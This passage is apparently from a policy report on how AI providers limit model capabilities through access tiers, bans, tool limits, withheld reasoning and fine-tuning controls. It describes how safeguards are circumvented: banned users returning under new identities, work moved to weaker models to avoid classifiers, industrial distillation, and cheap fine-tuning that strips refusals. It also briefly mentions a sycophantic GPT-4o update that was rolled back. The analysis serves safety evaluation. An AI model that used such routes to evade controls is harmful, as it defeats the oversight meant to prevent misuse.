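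Approval greatly affects what a customer can get done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an internal OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5%. Refusals probably account for most of that gap, since the Cyber version is a more permissive form of Sol. GPT-6 Cyber appears to be more skilled as well as more permissive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on CyberScoop, reports OpenAI's claim that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Evidence about what Astra cannot do would therefore reveal little about the model that Red customers use.

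Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the general release, Claude Fable 5.1, and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that the safeguards for the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are a configuration Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. Fable 5 passes some risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

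Anthropic therefore has to base its safety case for Fable 5.1, the general release, on the safeguards, and its case for Mythos 5.1, the restricted release, on the vetting of users. It can't argue that Fable 5.1's weights lack an ability that Mythos 5.1 has. A developer that published the weights could not keep the general and restricted releases separate.

Tiers also create problems for defenders. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, had a similar problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable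 misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models in the investigation. Vetting might have prevented this, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the emergency.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, should define the tiers. Their scheme would leave simple teaching models open to anonymous users, ask for more identification as capability rises, and keep the weights of the most capable systems unpublished. They don't claim that this would end misuse, and they offer no test of how well vetting works. At present, a customer turned away by one company can try another, a weakness that shared tiers would at least address.

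### Bans and people who come back

When a provider closes an account, it limits *D* for that account. Anthropic does this often, and it based one study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That number doesn't measure how many people were behind those accounts or how many others Anthropic missed.

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could help someone develop biological weapons. It banned the accounts but did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, since all the research could also have had legitimate uses.

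In the first case, a safety classifier blocked a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026 it banned every account it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised where the traffic came from. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of what customers ask. Anthropic could see some of this activity and kept closing accounts, but it could not keep the platform cut off for long.

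The other cases show that account controls are only part of the protection. A researcher working on avian influenza used Claude from an unsupported region for several weeks, exchanging thousands of messages. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the high-risk work, so the researcher used two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. The classifiers limited this researcher more than the account controls did. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A daily quota can't prevent a task that short without also preventing ordinary work, and a ban would come after the draft was finished.

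The last two cases involved toxins, and the classifiers let most of the work through, as they were designed to. Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. Those rules would not have applied to researchers doing the same work from a supported country.

Anthropic concludes that providers can offer advanced biological capabilities safely only to trusted users, and that they will need evidence about accounts and institutions as well as some retained data. The cases support the first conclusion fairly well, because the classifiers could not identify the purpose of the research from the requests alone. They are weaker evidence that trusted access would be enough, because they include only people Anthropic caught and so can't show what share of such users it catches. Anthropic also says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. As CBS News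 points out, Anthropic could investigate only because the models ran on its service.

### Distillation

A model's capabilities can also leave the provider's servers despite account limits. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to a large set of inputs and trains a second model to imitate them. Distillation is a standard and legitimate way to produce a capable model at lower cost, but Anthropic calls it illicit when done covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The new model runs on its owner's computers without the original's quotas or safeguards.

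OpenAI and Google have also raised the alarm about distillation of their models, but Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations. It attributes these campaigns, with high confidence, to five Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Accounts that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 on the peak day |
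| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | – |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

If these figures are right, rate limits could hardly have mattered. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged fewer than 860 a day, while Anthropic's current Start tier allows 1,000 requests a minute to the same generation of Opus models. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through its network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. With the invented quota of 5 million tokens per account per day, a network that size could use 26.9 billion tokens a day, enough for almost 900 tasks of 30 million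 tokens each.

Bans had limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Companies can also buy a model's outputs without having accounts of their own. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude.

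Anthropic has responded by trying to recognize whole organizations instead of single accounts, and by making Claude's output less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the original. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to extract Fable's cyber abilities after the safeguards degraded its results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no extraction attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved customers can use. This is some evidence that vetting works, though Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

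The attributions come from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names. During the July 2026 debate over Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this and wrote that the company had never advocated one. He does want governments to crack down on large-scale distillation.

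It is also unclear how much capability these campaigns transferred, because the number of exchanges measures only how much data a developer collected. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It adds that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about biology or hacking, but it gives no figures for either finding. Amodei says distillation cannot produce a model equal to the leading American ones but can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of them. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much of the developers' progress came from distillation and how much from their own research.

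Distillation undermines the claim that limits on the hosted model keep its abilities from becoming widely available, especially if the developer of the distilled model publishes its weights. It does not affect whether claims about the original weights are true.

### Withdrawing a model

A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can take down its download page, which makes the model harder to find, but it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already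 have.

Toh and Jain add that the developer can no longer update the safeguards on a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a fixed version, but users can keep the old one.

Withdrawing access to a hosted model also has limits. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the avian influenza researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, so retiring one model is of little use if another can do the same work. A provider also cannot take back answers it has already given, so a research plan stays on the customer's computer and any model trained on those answers keeps running.

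Still, a developer that can withdraw access doesn't have to know as much before release. Tests set only a lower bound on *c*(*m*, *a*), so someone may later discover how to get much more out of the same weights. A hosted provider can watch for such discoveries and promise to restrict the model if one brings it too close to the danger threshold. The developer of an open-weight model has to leave enough margin at release to cover techniques invented later, for as long as people keep copies.

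## Restrictions on tools and on the software around the model

While an account is open, a provider can also limit the tools a model uses. The provider can switch off tools that run on its own servers, but a customer can connect the model to almost any other program by passing text back and forth.

### One tool call of each kind

Suppose a customer asks Claude about a recent news event and enables web search in the request. Claude writes a search query, and Anthropic's servers run the search and add the results to the conversation. Claude reads them and may search again several times before it answers. The customer's software does nothing during these steps. Anthropic limits how many times they can repeat in one request, but a customer who reaches the limit can send the unfinished conversation back and let Claude continue.

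OpenAI runs similar tools on its own servers, and those listed in its *GPT-6 Astra* include web search, file search, a code interpreter and a hosted shell (a command line on OpenAI's computers). A provider can withdraw any of these tools from one model or from all its models. For example, Anthropic left web fetch (which retrieves the contents of a web page) out of Claude Opus 5, although the previous Opus model had it. A provider can also restrict a tool, for example by running code on a machine with no internet access, though this works only as long as the isolation holds.

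Suppose the customer wants the weather in Paris, the example in OpenAI's *Function calling*. The customer's software sends the model the question and a description of a function called get_weather, which takes a location. The model replies with a request to call get_weather for Paris. The customer's software looks up the temperature and sends it back with the earlier messages, and the model writes that it is 25°C. OpenAI's servers never run the lookup. The steps would be the same if the customer replaced the weather function with one that scans a network.

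Some tools that sound like part of the model also run on the customer's side. Anthropic publishes standard formats for memory, shell commands, text editing and control of a desktop or browser, but the customer's software carries out the operations. When a developer's agent uses the memory tool, it stores its notes wherever the developer chose. Anthropic could stop supporting the format, but the developer would still have the notes and could paste them into the next request.

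In an intermediate arrangement, the provider's servers connect to a tool that a third party runs. OpenAI supports this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI could refuse to connect to a particular service, but the customer could then call the service directly and pass the results to the model.

### Tools without a tool feature

A provider could go further and reject every request that includes a tool description. This would inconvenience customers, but it wouldn't stop them from connecting tools. OpenAI explains that its servers insert the descriptions into the system message, in a syntax the model learned in training, and that it charges for them as ordinary input. A customer could write similar instructions in the prompt, telling the model to write each command on a line that starts with a particular word. The customer's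 software would look for that word, run the command and paste the output into the next message.

This method is less reliable than the official one. Anthropic says that Claude makes fewer mistakes with the standard formats because it was trained on thousands of successful examples of their use. Anthropic also advises developers against extracting decisions from free text, which implies that some already do. Customers can no longer force recent models to call a tool, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which suggests explaining in the prompt when the tool applies instead.

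To stop homemade tools, a provider would have to recognize them from the conversation. This is difficult because a programmer who runs a suggested command by hand and pastes in the error message produces almost the same text as a program that does it automatically. The speed and number of requests might distinguish the two. But the provider would then be judging what a customer is doing and whether to allow it, so the restriction would have become a safeguard and could fail as other safeguards do.

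### What the provider can withhold

Providers have firmer control over information that exists only on their servers. A customer can build a scaffold around a hosted model, but the scaffold can use only the part of that information that the API returns.

The most valuable thing a host can withhold is probably the model's reasoning. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 returns its reasoning in blocks with the text left blank. The customer's software sends the blocks back with the next request so that Claude can use them. Anthropic ties each block to the model that wrote it and to the conversation before it. If the software edits an earlier message, the API may reject the request. If the software switches to a model that can't read the blocks, the API drops them. Classifiers may also decline requests that push Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer.

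These rules give the provider's own context management an advantage over a customer's. A scaffold that rewrites the history to shorten it risks losing the reasoning. Anthropic's compaction service produces a signed summary of the conversation and, under certain conditions, keeps the reasoning in later messages valid. Anthropic offers this service to customers but could withdraw it or reserve it for its own apps.

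Providers can also withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, which let users rank candidate answers by confidence. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can get these only with reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. The same restriction applies to temperature and top_p, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7*. Losing them probably matters little for most dangerous tasks, since customers can still try repeatedly and compare the results.

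Anyone who runs downloaded weights can see the full reasoning, read the probabilities and choose the sampling settings.

### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

A September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much context management can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

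ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from its semi-private games, which are not open for public play:

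| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

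The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with better context management, and the higher-scoring run cost less. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so a safety case that relied on the Standard harness at that setting would have understated what the model could score by 80.5 points.

The table also shows that capping reasoning effort at low would have cut Astra's best score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 2 points in the other. Part of the reason is that scores near 100% leave no room for effort to help, and harder games might again show a difference between effort levels. Still, an evaluator can't assume that an effort cap will have the same effect in one harness as in another.

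OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI reviewed the failed attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

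ARC Prize's Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but the higher score matters more for a safety case, because *c*(*m*, *a*) is a best result and OpenAI recommends the settings that produced it to its API customers.

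Comparisons between models are misleading if the scaffolds differ. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, the figures that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra still led Sol by a very large margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

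If OpenAI withheld its context management from customers, they would not necessarily be limited to 62.7%, because the Standard harness is minimal by design and they could write a better one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The developer is describing its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games, since the official one comes from the semi-private games. If the claim is even roughly right, an outside team was able to close most of the gap between a basic scaffold and a very good one.

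ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's scaffold with a sandbox where the model could write and run code. Astra built its own software for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Because a model that can run code can make its own tools, a list of the tools an evaluator supplied would leave out some of the tools the model used.

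### Tests with dangerous capabilities

Results from games are only indirect evidence about dangerous work, where few published studies compare models with and without tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 system card, reports that the model o3 did better on factual questions with browsing than without it, but the questions were about harmless facts.

The closest comparison in biology comes from SecureBio, which tests models for OpenAI before release. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model took World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge. It scored 68% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and about 68% without Codex. Codex made no visible difference, which is plausible for questions that depend on what the model already knows.

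Tools should matter more for tasks that involve doing something, but I know of no equivalent comparison there.

SecureBio's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, show that outsiders can supply the tools without the developers' help. SecureBio gave hosted and open-weight models the same scaffold, with a command line, Python and specialist programs such as a simulator for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with the tools, including bad indentation in its scripts. A better scaffold could catch such errors, so the model's scores may understate what a more careful user could get from it.

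Astra's cyber abilities also depend on tools, according to OpenAI. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". Many of those tools are ordinary programs that a customer can install. OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions, as one would expect if withholding its own tools would not have been enough.

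### Apps, APIs and downloaded weights

Tool limits are strongest in a consumer app, where the provider writes the scaffold, chooses the tools and decides what the model remembers between conversations. A user can still carry out the model's instructions by hand and paste the results into the chat. This works almost as well as a tool for a short task, but for an attack that needs hundreds of commands it is slow and the user has to attend to it constantly. An app without tools can therefore support a claim that the model won't carry out long tasks on its own, if the provider also prevents users from operating the app with software.

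The same claim would be much weaker for a general API. A provider could truthfully state that its servers give the model no internet access while a customer's program fetches web pages and sends the text to the model. The declared envelope must therefore include any tool a customer could reasonably connect, even if the provider doesn't offer it. The provider can exclude its own context management software if it actually withholds that software from customers, but it should then test the model with the best substitute that outsiders can build.

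Once users have downloaded the weights, there are no tool limits to declare. Users can also wait for better scaffolds and run the old weights in them. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and outside teams were still building ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds for it in 2026, in a competition with cash prizes. Extra software doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winning entry got its best score with all its additional software switched off. But if the model handles a new scaffold badly, a user can train it on that scaffold.

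## Fine-tuning by a provider's customers and by anyone with the weights

Customers of a hosted model can build their own scaffold, but they can't retrain the model by themselves, because training changes the weights and the provider keeps those. A provider can therefore refuse to fine-tune a model for anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic now appear to offer almost no fine-tuning of their newest models. People who have downloaded a model's weights can train it without anyone's permission. They can train it to stop refusing harmful requests and to get better at tasks it previously did badly.

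### A hosted fine-tuning job

Suppose a company wants a model that answers support questions in its house style. Following OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, it first collects a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the answer it wants. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones.

OpenAI can refuse the company before the company uploads any data. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since July 2, it has also refused those from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

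If the company is eligible, it uploads the file and OpenAI screens it. OpenAI rejects the file if too many examples violate its usage policies, or if the file is meant to produce a model whose outputs would violate them. Microsoft runs a similar check when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, Foundry. If Microsoft finds harmful content above a set severity, it stops the job, tells the customer which categories failed (hate, self-harm or violence, for example) and doesn't charge for the attempt.

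Screening also blocks some legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file even though its moderation model had flagged nothing in it. The same file had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a provider that makes its screening stricter should expect more such complaints.

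The company then chooses a base model and a training method from the provider's list. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a third method, in which the model tries each task several times, a grader supplied by the customer scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The provider can refuse any of these methods for any model, and it decides how much of the model to change. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Foundry trains only a small subset of the parameters, which makes the work faster and cheaper.

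Training takes minutes or hours, and then the provider tests the tuned model. OpenAI checks the model's behavior in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. Microsoft also tests for harmful responses before a customer can deploy a tuned model. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft completes its safety evaluations before it makes the partly trained version available.

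If the model passes, the company receives a model name to use in its API requests. OpenAI keeps the new weights, so it can still meter the company's use, close its account or retire the model. Fine-tuned models last only as long as their base models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026, as the removal date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

Microsoft adds a control inside the customer's organization. Ordinary users may train a model, but only someone with an owner's role may deploy it. This helps the company supervise its employees, but it doesn't restrain a company whose owner wants a harmful model.

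### Which models customers can train

The published options mostly cover older or smaller models:

| Developer of the model | Models that customers can train | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through its own API | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing customers only, with no new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions; o4-mini; GPT-5 | Azure subscription; GPT-5 by private preview only |
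| Google | Gemini 2.5 models; some newer ones, according to less certain reports | Through Google's cloud platform, not the Gemini API |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Through Amazon Bedrock |

OpenAI is closing its entire fine-tuning service. It will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, about a week after it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, so a customer who trains a model just before the deadline will have only days to use it. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered only for o4-mini, ended sooner. OpenAI scheduled that model and its tuned versions for removal in October 2026.

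Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on different terms. Its May 2026 documentation lists GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning in private preview, although OpenAI's June documentation restricted that method to o4-mini. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft advertised Foundry as the only place where current customers could keep training those two models. A safety case that excluded fine-tuning based on OpenAI's rules alone would therefore have missed customers who trained the models through Microsoft. The declared envelope has to cover every company that serves the weights and the most permissive terms any of them offers.

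Google also has two routes. *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says that the API has had no tunable model since May 2025, though Google plans to bring the feature back. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes it as still available on the cloud platform, but accounts differ on which models it covers. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news aggregator StreamingMeme, says that Google's documentation lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as well as the 2.5 series. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from the same month, a customer could see only the 2.5 models and asked Google for access to 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they understood to be in restricted preview. Both accounts would be right if Google listed the newer models before opening them to everyone.

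Anthropic has offered customers the least fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for that model, then Anthropic's most compact, and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Sagar Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere, wrote in 2026 that customers cannot tune any later Claude model. His claim comes from a vendor's blog rather than from Anthropic or Amazon, so it is less certain than the 2024 announcement.

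These limits may have little to do with safety. OpenAI gives no reason for closing its fine-tuning service. Sawers (2026), writing for the software company Tessl, connects the decision to newer models that need less fine-tuning. The motive doesn't change what customers can do today, but a company that dropped fine-tuning because few customers wanted it might bring it back if demand returned. A developer that relies on the restriction in a safety case should commit to keeping it, or to revising the case before reopening the service.

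### Why refusing the service is the stronger limit

Researchers have found that customers can get harmful training past a provider's data screening. A provider could improve its screening but would still have to judge every file correctly. Unlike data screening, which is a safeguard, refusing to train a model at all is an affordance limit and doesn't depend on recognizing what a customer intends.

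Even perfect screening for harmful content could let through training data that makes a model more dangerous. A security company might submit thousands of examples of legitimate penetration testing, none of which breaks any rule, and get back a model that is better at breaking into networks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a downloaded model for ordinary scientific or security work can produce dangerous capability as a byproduct. The same applies to a hosted model. OpenAI's 13 categories might not catch this change either, because they cover what the tuned model is willing to write and don't test its skill.

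The notation introduced earlier makes the difference clear. Let *V* be the set of all versions of a model that customers can train and then use, including the original *m*. If *a* includes fine-tuning and *b* contains everything else in *a*, then

*c*(*m*, *a*) = the largest value of *c*(*m*′, *b*) for any *m*′ in *V*.

If the provider offers no fine-tuning, *V* contains only *m*. If it does offer fine-tuning, *V* contains every version that could pass the checks, including versions no customer has trained yet. Tests of *m* alone can't support an inability claim about that set. The provider would have to train the most dangerous version it could within the limits of its own service, and test that. Alternatively, it could repeat its dangerous-capability tests on each tuned model before deployment, which would be expensive for a service with many customers. Microsoft says hundreds of customers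 use tuned versions of just two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A provider can limit fine-tuning to old models, to supervised training, or to customers it has vetted. Offering fewer training methods makes *V* smaller. A tuned version of an old model may still be weaker than the provider's current model, in which case it adds nothing to what customers can already do, but the provider should test whether this is true. Vetting customers leaves *V* the same size but limits who can use it, so it can fail in the same ways as other account controls, such as when someone steals a customer's key.

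Of the four kinds of limit in the table at the start, a ban on fine-tuning is the hardest for a hosted customer to get around. A customer can avoid a token quota by using several accounts, and can connect forbidden tools by passing text between them and the model, but no sequence of requests changes the weights. The nearest substitute is to put examples in the prompt, which an evaluator can include in ordinary tests of *m*. Microsoft describes fine-tuning as a way to use more examples than a prompt can hold. Distillation produces a different model, whose abilities the ban doesn't control.

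Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that researchers removed safeguards from both a downloadable model, Llama 2, and a hosted one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concludes that restricting open weights closes off only one route and leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes hosting makes fine-tuning safe. Gomes also says that the risk applies to most commercial offerings, but the table above suggests that this is no longer true of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider can close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, but a developer can't stop others from fine-tuning weights it has already published.

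Gomes's broader argument, that restrictions push people toward channels with less supervision, is harder to answer. A company that can no longer tune a GPT model may turn to an open-weight one. Foundry already offers training for four open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A customer Microsoft refused could download the same weights and train them elsewhere. Ending hosted fine-tuning therefore strengthens claims about the hosted model but may not reduce the total amount of harmful fine-tuning.

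### Training away refusals

People who train a downloaded model choose the data, the method and how much of the model to change, and no one else needs to see the data. They can also skip the safety tests or ignore the results.

The easiest change is to remove the model's refusals. According to a 2024 policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), researchers overrode many of a hosted model's guardrails for about 20 cents in fees. The tuned model became more willing to help with a wide range of harmful requests, including some unlike anything in its training examples. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mostly exposed existing behavior rather than taught the model new behavior. The models are old, but the price suggests how little computing the job took. Gomes cites a more recent AISI finding that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models in minutes.

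Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Developers therefore can't assume that attackers who remove refusals will end up with a worse model.

Most users don't have to do even this work, because one person can remove the refusals and publish the modified model. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users were increasingly publishing modified versions as well as using the originals. On a hosted service, a customer who got a harmful model past the checks could not publish its weights, and the provider could delete the model once it noticed.

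Some people modify open models for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found text models tuned for malicious tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own business may make it less safe and won't know unless it tests the result.

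Gomes identifies a gap in European law. European Commission guidelines give someone who modifies a general-purpose model a provider's legal obligations only if the modification is significant, which they judge by how much computing power it takes. Removing refusals takes too little to count, even though it may increase the danger more than a much larger training run on harmless data.

Once a model's weights are public, its refusals don't count in a safety case as evidence that it lacks dangerous skills. The developer has to test a version with the refusals removed. Methods that make refusals harder to remove would change this only if they held up against a determined user. The developer also has to ask whether further training could add dangerous skills that the released model lacks.

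### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer both questions before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result. They observed that developers of earlier open-weight models had instead estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

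OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train it much further. OpenAI played the role using its best internal methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

The study used one kind of fine-tuning to remove refusals, with the results described above, and another to try to raise capability in a particular field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on relevant tasks with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on hacking challenges in a coding environment. It left out self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it judged gpt-oss far from the danger level for that risk and thought this kind of training was unlikely to raise that capability much.

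The researchers compared the tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

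On OpenAI's own tests, the tuned model generally came out below o3. The biology results were as follows:

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in lab protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
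| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that go wrong) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On four more biology tests run by SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the tuned model performed below o3. The researchers tried other approaches there, including supervised training and better scaffolding, but only briefly and with very little gain.

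Gryphon Free Response most clearly shows why refusals can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on this test because it mostly refused to answer, so that score gave almost no information about its knowledge. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. Some of the improvement on the biology tests came from greater skill, though. On the tests that involved debugging lab protocols, the tuned model remained well short of the experts despite training aimed at that weakness.

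OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by roughly halving some of the biological data in its initial training. To see whether this had worked, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have made little difference. The researchers suggest that an adversary might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biological text, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

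### More answers and a majority vote

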